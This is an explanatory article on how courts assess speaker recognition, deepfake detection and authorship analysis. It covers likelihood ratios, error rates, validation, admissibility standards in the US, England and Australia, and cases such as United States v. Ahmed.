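# Speaker recognition, deepfake detection and authorship analysis as courtroom evidence, and how they can be deceived

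## What do these tools measure, and what must a court decide about them?

Speaker recognition, deepfake detection and authorship analysis are used to infer where a recording, an image or a piece of writing came from. Speaker recognition software compares two recordings and scores how strongly they point to the same voice; when the output is a yes or no, engineers call the task speaker verification. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with generative AI to pass for a genuine record, and a deepfake detector scores how likely a recording or image is to be synthetic. Authorship analysis infers who wrote a text from features of its language. AI-text detectors, which are newer, score how likely a text is to have come from a language model. When a party brings such a result to court, a judge must decide whether to admit it, and then a judge or jury must decide how far to believe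 it.

Suppose a shopkeeper gets a phone call from someone threatening to burn down the shop, and the phone records nine seconds of the call. Police suspect a former employee and have a recorded interview with him, so the prosecution's expert uses speaker recognition software to compare the two recordings. The former employee says the voice on the call isn't his.

A tenant might sue her landlord and offer a phone video in which he kicks in her door. The landlord might say the video is a deepfake and hire an analyst, whose detector flags the file as synthetic.

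Or a hospital manager sues a nurse he believes wrote an anonymous letter accusing him of taking bribes. A linguist compares the letter with two years of the nurse's emails. The nurse's lawyer answers that many people on the ward write that way, or that a chatbot could have produced the letter.

### From a file to a statement

In each dispute, the software begins by turning the material into numbers. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes how this works for speech. An automatic system typically measures the sound every 10 milliseconds, over a 20-millisecond window. Each window yields about 14 numbers for the shape of the spectrum, meaning how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The system also records how fast those numbers change and how fast that rate changes, which brings the total to about 42. Traditional systems pool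 all the windows, whether they contain vowels or consonants.

Authorship tools count features of a text, such as how often the writer uses "of" or "but", which letter sequences recur, and where the commas go. Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. A deepfake detector usually analyzes the pixels or the sound wave, using a neural network that has learned from labeled examples which patterns separate genuine files from synthetic ones.

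A model then compares the numbers with reference material and produces a score. For the phone call and the letter, the reference is a known sample, the interview or the emails. The landlord's analyst has no known sample, so the detector can only compare the video with the genuine and fake files its developers trained it on. It may score a fake as genuine if the fake was made in a way those files did not cover.

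Scores from voice systems reflect both how similar two recordings are and how typical their features are among speakers, but their absolute values are not interpretable, according to Morrison and Enzinger. A score of 3.2 is high or low only in comparison with the scores the same system gives to pairs of recordings known to come from the same speaker and pairs known to come from different speakers.

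The simplest way to turn the score into a statement is to set a threshold and report "match" or "fake" only when the score is above it. That suits a bank that checks callers' voices, because the bank must either let the caller in or not. Its client has also cooperated by recording a sample, and can call again from a quiet room. The man who threatened the shopkeeper was not trying to be identified, and his call may be short, noisy and compressed by a mobile network. The court needs to know how strong the evidence against him is, and a threshold hides this because a score just over the line and a score far over it produce the same word.

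The alternative is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one side's account is true than if the other's is. For the phone call, it is the probability of getting such a score if the employee made the call, divided by the probability of getting it if someone else did. Practitioners calculate the ratio by calibration, a statistical step, often logistic regression, that uses many comparisons with known answers to estimate how much more often each score occurs for same-speaker pairs than for different-speaker pairs. Forensic voice comparison has used calibration only since about 2007.

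The likelihood ratio depends on who "someone else" could be. The relevant population is the group that the speaker or author could have come from if it was not the suspect. Suppose the anonymous letter contains an odd phrase that the nurse always uses. If 1 letter-writer in 1,000 across the country would use it, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. But if only hospital staff could have known what the letter reveals, and the phrase is ward slang that 1 in 5 of them would use, the same evidence gives a ratio of 5. A voice expert must likewise choose the population's sex, language and accent. If the expert compares a local man with speakers from the whole country, features he shares with all his neighbors will count as evidence against him.

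### How often the tools are wrong

A tool that tests for some feature can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the feature in which the tool reports it. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the feature in which the tool misses it. Speaker recognition tests for a shared voice, so a false positive harms the innocent employee. The deepfake detector tests for fakery, so a false positive harms the tenant with a genuine video, and a false negative harms the landlord whom somebody has framed.

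Moving a tool's threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. Researchers therefore often compare tools by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. This measure is useful for ranking tools but a poor guide for a court, because the expert in the case may have used a different threshold, and because it gives both errors equal weight, which a criminal court does not.

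Each of these figures describes a tool's performance only on the material used to measure it. Validation means testing a tool on material that resembles the case material and whose true answer is known. That resemblance is hard to achieve. Case recordings may contain only a few seconds of speech, along with traffic noise, echo and compression, and the call and the police interview will differ in most of these respects. Morrison and Enzinger warn that such mismatches can make one speaker sound like two or hide real differences between two speakers. They call an automatic system "garbage in garbage out" unless an expert chooses training and test data that fit the case.

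### What a flag is worth

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the landlord's detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. Its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 5%. Its equal error rate lies between the two, because lowering the threshold would catch more fakes and flag more genuine files until the rates met. A flag is 90/5 = 18 times as probable if the file is fake as it is if the file is genuine, so the likelihood ratio is 18.

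It is tempting to hear this as "the video is 95% certain to be fake". That does not follow. The chance that a flagged file is fake depends also on how common fakes were among such files to begin with. Here is what happens to 10,000 files under two assumptions:

| | 1 file in 100 is fake | Half the files are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake files flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Genuine files flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
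| Chance that a flagged file is fake | about 15% | about 95% |
| Chance that an unflagged file is fake | about 0.1% | about 10% |

In odds, the same calculation is starting odds × likelihood ratio = new odds. With 1 fake in 100, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 18 to 99, which is 18 chances in 117, or about 15%. Most flagged files in the first column are genuine because there were so many genuine files for the detector to get wrong.

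The detector cannot supply the starting proportion. Its developers may have tested it on equal numbers of fake and genuine files, but they chose that mixture for convenience, and it is no guide to how many of the videos that tenants offer in court are fake. There is also no agreed count of how many contested videos turn out to be fake. Even a good count would be only a starting point, because the odds in this dispute depend on facts outside the file, such as whether a neighbor heard the door, whether the landlord was in town, and whether the tenant had the means to make a fake. Weighing those facts is the job of the judge or jury. An expert who testifies to a 95% chance that the video is fake has assumed that, before the analysis, it was equally likely to be fake or genuine.

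The likelihood ratio of 18 is only as reliable as the validation behind it. Suppose the tenant's video had passed through a messaging app that compresses files, and the detector flags 30% of genuine files compressed that way while still catching 90% of fakes. The likelihood ratio drops to 3. Even if the video was as likely to be fake as genuine before the test, a flag would then mean a 75% chance that it is fake.

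### Getting the item itself into evidence

Evidence is admissible if a judge allows the judge or jury deciding the facts to consider it. In the tenant's case, the judge must decide whether to admit the video and, under a different test, the evidence of the analyst who challenges it.

The video needs authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this. The text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, with amendments to December 2024, requires the tenant to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the video is what she claims. This is a low bar, because the judge need only find that a reasonable jury could believe her. Her testimony that she filmed the scene is normally enough. For the phone call, the rule's examples include the opinion of anyone who has heard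 the suspect's voice in circumstances that connect it with him, so the shopkeeper could identify a former employee without software. An expert or the jury may compare the letter with writings known to be the nurse's, and the letter's contents and circumstances may also count.

Deepfakes make this arrangement less reliable because an honest witness may authenticate a fake. Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a chapter of the manual on science that US federal judges use. In a summary of the chapter, the litigator Nick Dellefave writes that a witness may be unable to tell a fake from the real thing, and that a fake can influence the witness's memory.

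One provision of Rule 901 does concern accuracy, 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that several federal judges have used it to demand proof of reliability, which is harder to establish than authenticity. The provision seems to matter little in practice. The essay's search for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 found nineteen that discussed it, and the party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two.

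### Getting the expert into evidence

The analyst's opinion has to pass a stricter test, which has changed a good deal in a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the method lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. Federal and state courts widely adopted that test, and some states, including New York, still use it. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that a judge applying *Frye* could more or less go by how many scientists in the field accepted the method.

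In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test and made federal judges themselves responsible for checking reliability. It offered five factors, none of them decisive:

- whether the technique can be, or has been, tested;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
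- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control its use;
- how far the relevant scientists accept it.

Two later Supreme Court cases apply to the imagined disputes. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the justices held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert who validated a voice system on clear studio recordings and then applied it to nine seconds of phone audio could face that objection. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to experts who rely on experience rather than science, which would include the linguist who identifies the nurse's style by feel.

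Rule 702 now incorporates this case law, which lawyers still call the Daubert standard. The expert must be qualified, and the party calling the expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help, that it is based on enough facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The "more likely than not" wording was added in December 2023. It was always the standard, but many judges had been leaving weak data and misapplied methods for the jury to sort out.

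The 2023 amendment was also aimed at experts who overstate their conclusions, as Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the federal committee on evidence rules, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Capra wanted a flat ban on overstatement, having found it in the testimony of forensic experts in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The Department of Justice opposed the ban, and others feared endless disputes over adverbs. The committee settled for a small change of wording, so that the judge now looks at whether the *opinion* reflects a reliable application of the method. Under an official note, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty where the method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible. The committee rejected an earlier draft that would have required forensic methods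 to be accurate "for its intended use", as shown by studies under appropriate conditions. A federal judge can therefore insist on validation in the conditions of the case under Rule 702, but the rule does not explicitly require it.

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how a court can apply the factors to software. Prosecutors used a program called STRmix to analyze a DNA mixture from a gun, and it gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favor of the defendant having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result. The appeals court reversed, citing tests on laboratory-made mixtures, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, a 99.1% rate of correctly excluding people who had not contributed, standards from a national association and wide use in government laboratories. The National Academies present the case as a model of the analysis. A similar record would be hard to assemble for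 a deepfake detector that its maker updated last month.

Dellefave asks whether a court applying the factors to an AI tool would be testing the sensors, the algorithm, the training data, or the whole system. Error rates may also change when the tool is used on a local population instead of a national sample or a tidy laboratory database. He expects courts to judge each application separately, with no single landmark ruling like the one that settled DNA analysis.

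Put the tenant and the landlord side by side and the rules look lopsided. She gets her video before the jury with evidence that could support a finding. He has to persuade the judge that his analyst's method is probably reliable. There is sense in this, since jurors can judge a witness who says "I filmed it" more easily than they can judge a neural network. But a fake can clear the lower bar on a liar's word, while the detector that would expose it fails the higher one. (The evidence committee has drafted a Rule 707 on AI output offered without an expert and a Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes, neither of them in force.)

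Once evidence is admitted, the judge or jury decides its weight, which is how much they believe it. Opposing parties usually try to reduce that weight through cross-examination and their own experts. The line between weight and admissibility is easier to state than to apply. Under the 2023 note, an expert's failure to read every study is a question of weight if the expert still has a sufficient basis, but an expert without a sufficient basis should not testify.

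### England and Australia

The *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2023) set out the test for expert opinion in criminal trials in England and Wales. The opinion is admissible if it is relevant, the court needs it because the matter is likely to be outside its own knowledge, the witness is competent, and the opinion is sufficiently reliable. Reliability became an express item in this list in May 2023, and Morgan's *Criminal Procedure Rules* quotes the expert witness Keith Rix on this requirement.

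Nine factors guide the judge on reliability, including the quality of the data, the validity of the method, whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty in any test result, whether other experts have reviewed the material, and where the expert stands if opinion in the field is divided. The judge must also look for flaws, such as an untested hypothesis, an unjustifiable assumption, or a method not appropriate for the particular case. The last of these covers the mismatched phone recording more plainly than anything in the text of Rule 702. Since November 18, 2025, the *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) has added another possible flaw, reliance on a method about which a body such as the Forensic Science Regulator has issued a material warning, and has required the expert to disclose the warning.

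The level of reliability required remains vague. The factors come from proposals made in 2011 by the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser. The Commission's draft bill would have defined "sufficiently reliable", but the government declined to introduce it, and the directions contain no definition (Ward, 2015, *‘A new and more rigorous approach’ to expert evidence*). Once the judge finds a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, the jury considers the competing views.

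Australia's test for admitting expert opinion is less demanding. The Evidence Acts shared by the Commonwealth, New South Wales, Victoria and some other jurisdictions have no equivalent of Rule 702's requirement that methods be reliable. Under section 79, a witness may give an opinion that is wholly or substantially based on "specialised knowledge" gained through training, study or experience. In *R v Tang* (2006), where an expert had compared a robber on security footage with the accused, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that the inquiry concerns specialized knowledge and should not add a separate test of reliability. The requirement still limits expert opinion to some extent, as the court found that the expert's opinion on identity went beyond any specialized knowledge she had shown.

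A judge in a criminal trial must also exclude prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice outweighs its probative value. But in *IMM v The Queen* (2016), a majority of the High Court held that the judge must assume the jury will accept the evidence when weighing the two, which leaves little room to exclude a method because nobody has shown that it works. If the shopkeeper's call came to trial in Sydney, the employee's lawyer would therefore have to raise a missing validation study mainly in cross-examination.

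## How accurate is speaker recognition in casework, and have courts accepted it?

Courts have ruled many times on experts who compared voices by eye or by ear, but seldom on the automatic systems that now perform best in tests. The best-documented US hearing on such a system ended without a ruling.

### From a voice to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the expert in the shopkeeper's case runs the nine-second call and the police interview through a current system. Like older systems, it measures the sound in short windows, but a neural network then condenses each recording into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The list is the same length whether the recording lasts nine seconds or forty minutes.

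In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review of research on voice and identity, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how developers build x-vectors, the common type of embedding. They train a network to tell apart the speakers in a large collection of recordings. The network processes the windows of a recording in sequence, pools the results over the whole recording, and passes them through further layers to predict the speaker. After training, the developers discard the prediction and keep the numbers from an inner layer. Those numbers had to capture the differences between speakers, so they are also useful for people who were never in the collection.

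Two embeddings of the same person's voice should be close together. Some systems measure closeness by the angle between the embeddings. Others use a second statistical model that has learned how much embeddings vary between recordings of one person and between different people.

Either way, the expert still has to calibrate the resulting score. For the shopkeeper's call, the expert needs recordings of many men from the relevant population who speak the caller's language, each recorded once over a similar phone line and once in a room like the interview room. The expert cuts the phone recordings to nine seconds, adds noise similar to that on the call, and runs hundreds of same-man and different-man pairs through the system. If scores like the one in the case are 12 times as common among same-man pairs as among different-man pairs, the likelihood ratio is 12. The same score could have produced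 a very different ratio if the expert had calibrated on clear one-minute recordings.

Matching the conditions is necessary because an embedding contains more than the speaker's identity. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which x-vectors still held information about the words spoken, the recording channel and the length of the recording. Two strangers on the same bad phone line may therefore score as more similar than they should. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026), a paper on making such systems explainable, points out that the embedding mixes pitch, voice quality, timing and channel in one list of numbers, so no one can work back from the score to the features behind it. The expert cannot tell the jury that the match rests on, say, the nasal vowels, and can check the system only by testing it.

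### How error grows as recordings get worse

Published error rates vary widely. Yang and colleagues give two for a standard benchmark made from online videos, and Basu, Bali and colleagues collect others in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (*Forensic Science International*, 2022). The last column below gives the likelihood ratio that a bare "match" would carry at the equal-error threshold, calculated from each error rate.

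| Test | Equal error rate | Worth of a "match" |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 system, online videos | 0.39% | about 255 |
| 2020 system, online videos | 0.87% | about 114 |
| x-vector system, speakers of southern British English | 4% | 24 |
| Older system, 20 seconds of each recording | 7% | about 13 |
| Same older system, 5 seconds of each recording | 23% | about 3 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and between them the error rate tripled with shorter recordings. That system used i-vectors, the technology before x-vectors, and newer systems handle short recordings better. But nobody should present the benchmark figures in the top two rows in court as error rates for a case, as Yang and colleagues warn.

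Because any threshold hides the strength of the evidence, forensic researchers prefer a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalizes a system according to how misleading each of its likelihood ratios (LR) is:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

When two recordings come from the same man, a likelihood ratio of 100 has a penalty of 0.014. A ratio of 1, which gives the court no information, has a penalty of 1. A ratio of 1/100, which strongly supports the wrong conclusion, has a penalty of 6.7. So a perfect system would approach a Cllr of 0, a system that always gave a ratio of 1 would score exactly 1, and a system that scores above 1 does more harm than giving the court no likelihood ratio.

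Basu and colleagues used recordings that reproduce the conditions of a real Australian case. The unknown speaker is on a landline call with people talking in the background, and the known speaker is in an echoing interview room with a noisy ventilation system. In an earlier full test, an x-vector system called E3FS3 had a Cllr of 0.21. That test used 46 seconds of the call, 126 seconds of the interview and 9,831 pairs of recordings from 61 men. When the researchers cut both recordings to about 15 seconds and used 61 pairs, the Cllr rose to 0.42. They attribute the increase to the shorter recordings, though with only 61 pairs, chance may have contributed.

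On the short recordings, which were still longer than the shopkeeper's call, the likelihood ratios ranged from about 1/1,000 to about 750. These ratios are useful evidence, but they are far below the millions that courts hear in DNA cases.

Differences between the recordings being compared also reduce accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run blind tests of speaker recognition since 1996, found in its 2018 evaluation that differences in channel, duration and type of recording had substantial effects. The 2021 evaluation added comparisons between phone calls and audio from videos, and between recordings in different languages. Yang and colleagues review studies in which stress, illness, fatigue and age changed a person's voice. A man threatening to burn down a shop is unlikely to sound as he does in a police interview, and he may also disguise his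 voice.

Averages hide one more problem. According to *CoLMbo-SV*, a 2024 study of a forensic x-vector system found that a minority of speakers had much worse Cllr values than the rest, although the system did well overall. A defendant has no obvious way of knowing whether he is one of them. (Accent and sex can matter too, as a later section explains.)

### Experts who looked at voices

The first voice experts in American courts relied on charts of the energy in speech over time and frequency. The charts came from the sound spectrograph, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had invented. In 1944, two of the engineers wrote a secret report on using it to identify enemy radio speakers. Yang and colleagues find the report surprisingly careful. The two engineers warned that emotion, microphones and disguise change a voice, and they proposed counting how common each feature was among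 speakers.

Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell, dropped most of that caution in 1962. His examiners compared spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side, looking for a match. Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications and popularized the word "voiceprint". OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from a US committee that drafts forensic standards, reports that his examiners were high-school students with a week's training. The 99.65% also came from closed-set tests, in which the right speaker is always among the candidates, whereas in police work the speaker may not be.

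In a larger study at Michigan State University in 1972, 29 examiners made 34,996 comparisons. In the conditions closest to casework, they identified the wrong person about 6% of the time and wrongly ruled out the right one about 13% of the time. The researchers estimated that letting examiners pass when unsure would have cut these rates to 2% and 5%, but left a quarter of comparisons without an answer.

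Courts disagreed about whether to admit voice comparisons based on spectrograms. In *People v. King* (1968), a California appeals court rejected Kersta's evidence after he admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective. Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who testified for the defense, likened the process to palmistry. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999, with 22 for admission and 15 against. In *Pope v. State* (1988), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas upheld David Shawn Pope's sexual assault conviction and the use of spectrograms against him. A Texas jury had sentenced him to 45 years. DNA testing cleared him in 2001.

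The split depended a good deal on whom judges consulted. Morrison and Thompson report that, under the *Frye* test of general acceptance, courts that considered only the views of people who used the technique always admitted it, while courts that consulted scientists more broadly always excluded it. A 1979 National Research Council report found that neither theory nor representative data supported the method's assumptions. The FBI stopped offering spectrogram evidence in court but kept using spectrograms in investigations until 2011.

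The ruling that lawyers now cite is *United States v. Angleton*, decided in 2003 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The defendant, Robert Angleton, wanted the evidence admitted. His expert, Stephen Cain, had analyzed a voice on a tape that came from Roger Angleton. Cain followed the protocol of the American Board of Recorded Evidence. According to testimony summarized by JurisPro, a directory of expert witnesses, the board's founders had left an older association because they found its standards too stringent. Those standards required a second opinion and a statement of accuracy.

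Judge Rosenthal excluded Cain's testimony after a long *Daubert* hearing. She found that scientists did not widely accept the method and that its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. Morrison and Thompson found no later reported case in which spectrogram evidence survived a *Daubert* challenge, and courts in Louisiana, Michigan and Vermont had also excluded it.

Elsewhere, examiners still use voiceprints. Yang and colleagues quote a forensic laboratory in Maharashtra, India, that calls the voice "akin to a fingerprint". They also quote a Chinese police standard under which examiners compare "voiceprint features" and choose one of five conclusions. In an Interpol survey with replies from 69 countries, spectrogram methods were the most common in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America.

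### The Ahmed hearing

A federal court in New York considered the automatic approach in April 2015, in *United States v. Ahmed*, a terrorism prosecution. The government wanted to call a Swedish forensic practitioner who had compared five phone calls known to be those of a defendant named Yusuf with three other recordings. These were an internet video of a man with a bandana over his mouth and gunshots in the background, and two intercepted mobile calls. In most of the recordings the speaker mixed Swedish, Somali and Arabic.

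The practitioner listened for similarities in pronunciation, measured pitch and speaking rate, and compared the vowel resonances with those of 500 other speakers. He also ran Batvox, a commercial i-vector program that gives likelihood ratios. He then used his judgment to combine the results into a rating on a nine-level scale, where 0 meant no support for either side.

| Recording | Batvox's likelihood ratio | The expert's words for that result | His overall level |
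|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 54 seconds of speech | 35, then 158 on a second run | "support", then "extremely strong support" | +3 |
| Longer call, 82 seconds | 42 | "support" | +2 |
| Shorter call, 35 seconds, with electrical hum | 1/3.3 | "no support" | 0 |

On his scale, "extremely strong support" meant a likelihood ratio of a million or more, but the software had calculated a ratio of 158. Under cross-examination he agreed that he had departed from the software's figure because of his experience with mismatched recordings and his phonetic analysis, and that the court would have to take his word for it.

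Morrison and Thompson, who reviewed the hearing in detail, think the testimony should have been excluded. They disclose that Morrison advised Yusuf's defense, so they are not neutral, but most of their points can be checked against the transcript.

The practitioner defined the relevant population as young men in the Stockholm area who spoke Somali and fluent Swedish. He gave Batvox about 11,000 phone recordings, of which he thought 10 to 20 came from Somali Swedes, and the program picked the 45 closest to Yusuf. Even if it had picked every Somali Swede, more than half of the 45 would have been other people. The likelihood ratio therefore largely measured how much better the recordings fitted Yusuf than they fitted Swedes without a Somali accent. That comparison is much more favourable to the prosecution than one with other Somali Swedes.

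No one had tested the method either. The practitioner had worked on about 350 to 400 cases and knew of no blind test of his accuracy. The prosecution pointed to Batvox's high ranking in NIST's 2012 evaluation, but Batvox's maker had entered a research system in that evaluation, not the product used in the case. NIST says its results should not guide the choice of a commercial product, and it forbids participants from claiming that they won. Nine of the 41 references in the practitioner's report were conference talks without a peer-reviewed paper, and one of those talks had been canceled.

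After Batvox gave 35 for the video, the practitioner added a set of recordings meant to correct for the mismatch in sound, ran the program again and got 158. Morrison and Thompson accept that he believed the second analysis was better, and they credit him for reporting both. But they object that an expert who sees a result and then changes the system cannot show that the result did not prompt the change. The same objection applies to the call that slightly favored Yusuf, which the practitioner discounted because the recording was poor. Before running the program on that call, he should have decided whether the recording was good enough.

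Shortly after the hearing, the prosecution offered a plea bargain that the defense thought favorable, and the judge never ruled. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the government made the offer because it expected to lose. A ruling would have settled less than it might seem, because the practitioner's conclusions depended so little on the software.

### An Australian case and a test of its method

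*Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach* (Enzinger and Morrison, 2017) describes the evidence in the 2012 New South Wales trial of a woman accused of lodging fraudulent tax returns through the tax office's automated phone line. The line had recorded the caller saying "no" many times. The prosecution's expert heard a newer Australian pronunciation, close to "noi", in both the calls and the defendant's police interview. A small proportion of speakers use it, mostly women under 30. The expert also found a similar pitch in both, around 210 hertz.

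She offered no test of whether she could recognize the vowel or tell speakers apart by it. By her own account, the pitch was normal to slightly high for a woman, so it would fit many other callers. Her report concluded that there was "substantial support" for any other evidence against the defendant, which made the strength of the voice evidence depend on the rest of the case.

The defense hired Morrison, who criticized the method, and asked the judge to exclude the evidence. The judge admitted it because a New South Wales court had admitted spectrogram evidence in *R v Gilmore* in 1977. *Gilmore* had relied largely on American decisions of the early 1970s. American courts had turned away from the method by 2012, but *Gilmore* was still precedent in Australia.

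Enzinger and Morrison later tested the features the expert had used. They degraded recordings of 136 Australian women to resemble those in the case. They passed the phone recordings through a simulated mobile network, added artificial echo to the interviews, and added background noise from the case recordings to both. A statistical model then compared the women by the vowel in "no" and its pitch, over 86 same-speaker and 4,628 different-speaker pairs. Its Cllr was 0.834, which is close to useless. An ordinary automatic system of an older type, which didn't need anyone to mark vowels by hand, did better, with a Cllr of 0.401.

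The test used a model in place of the expert's ear, and its calls contained a median of three usable "no"s, compared with fifteen in the real call, so it doesn't establish how accurate she was. The model might have done better with more "no"s. But the person offering the evidence ought to have to show that it is reliable, and she had produced no test.

Combining the two systems lowered the Cllr to 0.360. Training the automatic system on more speakers lowered it to 0.363, without anyone having to mark 8,025 vowels.

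Australian courts have also heard more quantitative evidence. In a trial over a $150 million telephone fraud, an expert presented a voice comparison based on likelihood ratios. The phonetician Philip Rose described the case in 2013.

### Appeals in Northern Ireland and England

Northern Ireland's appeal court took a stricter line in *R v O'Doherty* (2002), holding that, with limited exceptions, the prosecution should not rely on an expert's listening without acoustic measurement as well. The disputed recording in this burglary case was a call to ambulance control. The prosecution's expert thought it "highly probable" that the defendant was the caller, and the jurors could compare the call with his voice as he gave evidence. The court quashed the conviction after the Criminal Cases Review Commission sent the case back.

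In *R v Flynn* (2008), England's Court of Appeal declined to impose the same rule, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The recording was so poor that the phonetic experts said they could not compare the voices. The court ruled that the trial judge should not have let police officers identify the speakers, but it thought that juries, properly directed, should be allowed to make their own comparison. Basu and colleagues find this curious, and it is hard to disagree, because there is little reason to think that jurors could make a comparison that specialists could not.

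In *R v Slade* (2015), the defense unsuccessfully offered an analysis from Batvox, an automatic speaker recognition program, to show that a defendant was not the speaker on a covert recording. *Counsel*'s review of the cases reported no known successful use of automatic speaker recognition in the English criminal courts. The *Slade* decision is weaker authority against the software than it looks, because the defense offered the analysis as fresh evidence on appeal, which has to clear a high bar whatever the method.

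More recently, a defendant named Khan, accused in a drugs conspiracy, appealed because the judge had let the jury compare voice messages from a phone with his police interviews when the defense had no voice expert. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, according to *Evidence Updater Summer 2023* (2023), a bulletin from the barristers' chambers KCH Garden Square. The judge had adequately directed the jury on the need to be sure.

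### Could jurors do it themselves?

Judges in several countries have assumed that listeners in court can compare voices without an expert. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge in Puerto Rico rejected a defendant's voice expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices. In an Ontario appeal in 2018, *R v Dunstan*, Morrison presented a likelihood ratio from an automatic system and a validation of that system under conditions like those of the case. The opposing lawyer asked why the judge could not simply listen.

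An expert who is no better than the jury at identifying speakers adds nothing, and Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) make doing better than the jury the condition for admitting such evidence. Their paper, *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, is the part of the same project that deals with groups who confer as a jury does.

In the 2022 study, Basu and colleagues tested individual listeners recruited online. All had at least an undergraduate degree, making them a rough stand-in for judges. After exclusions, 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers remained. Each listener heard the 61 pairs of 15-second recordings described above and could replay them at will. For each pair, the listener typed how many times more likely the voices' properties were if one man was speaking than if two were, or the reverse.

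Every listener did worse than the software. The best had a Cllr of 0.51, against the software's 0.42. More than half of the English speakers and three quarters of the Spanish speakers scored 1 or above, so a court would have done better to ignore them. More than 90% leaned toward "different speakers" compared with the software, probably because the two recordings sounded so unlike. This tendency might not protect defendants in court, because these listeners knew nothing of any case, and a juror who is looking at the accused may well lean the other way.

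One reviewer objected that the listeners had no training in likelihood ratios and that the researchers should have calibrated their answers. The researchers replied that nobody calibrates judges either. That is a good answer to the legal question, but it leaves open whether the listeners misheard the voices or chose poor numbers to express what they heard. Another study they cite suggests that mishearing explains a large part of the errors. Even after it pooled and calibrated the answers of British listeners, their best Cllr was 0.69, against 0.26 for an x-vector system. Individual listeners' equal error rates, which calibration does not affect, ranged from 13% to 67%, compared with 4% for the system.

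Some online volunteers surely tried less hard than a judge would, though the best of them presumably did try. E3FS3 is also the researchers' own system. Much of the published evidence on casework conditions comes from Morrison and his colleagues, who also testify and advise in these cases. Courts would be better served if more laboratories without that involvement ran similar tests.

Older research is more favorable to human listeners when recordings are very short, though not consistently. In one study, listeners beat i-vector systems on recordings under about 10 seconds. In another, an i-vector system given only five seconds of each recording beat the pooled answers of people who could listen for as long as they wanted, by 23% to 27%. A court therefore has little basis for assuming that either the software or the jury will do well on a nine-second call.

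### Trained ears

Unlike jurors, phoneticians compare voices professionally, and most practitioners still rely on them. According to OSAC's guide, about 60% of practitioners surveyed in 2019 combined trained listening with acoustic measurement. About 41% used automatic systems, considerably more than in 2011, and all of them also used human analysis.

There are good arguments for having a phonetician listen to the recordings. OSAC notes that a phonetician can judge voice quality, such as creakiness or breathiness, on recordings too poor for reliable measurement. A difference in regional accent can be strong evidence that the speakers are different people, because few people command two accents. Phoneticians also help define the relevant population, which software cannot do on its own. Basu and colleagues cite two comparisons in which forensic practitioners matched or beat the automatic systems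 of the time, although those systems predated x-vectors.

The objection is that nobody knows how good a particular expert is. Examiners' judgments differ, and an expert who knows the police theory may hear what it predicts. An expert who combines methods by judgment may also count the same similarity twice. In *Ahmed*, the practitioner interpreted the Batvox result as stronger because of his phonetic findings, then counted both toward his conclusion.

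OSAC is divided on how far to go beyond rejecting voiceprints. Its 2024 guide rejects them but expressly favors no other method. An earlier OSAC publication, *Essential scientific literature for human-supervised automatic approaches to forensic speaker recognition* (2021), sets out how one approach divides the work between the expert and the software. The expert chooses the population, the training recordings and the test recordings without knowing how those choices will affect the output. The software then does the measuring, and the expert can no longer influence the result.

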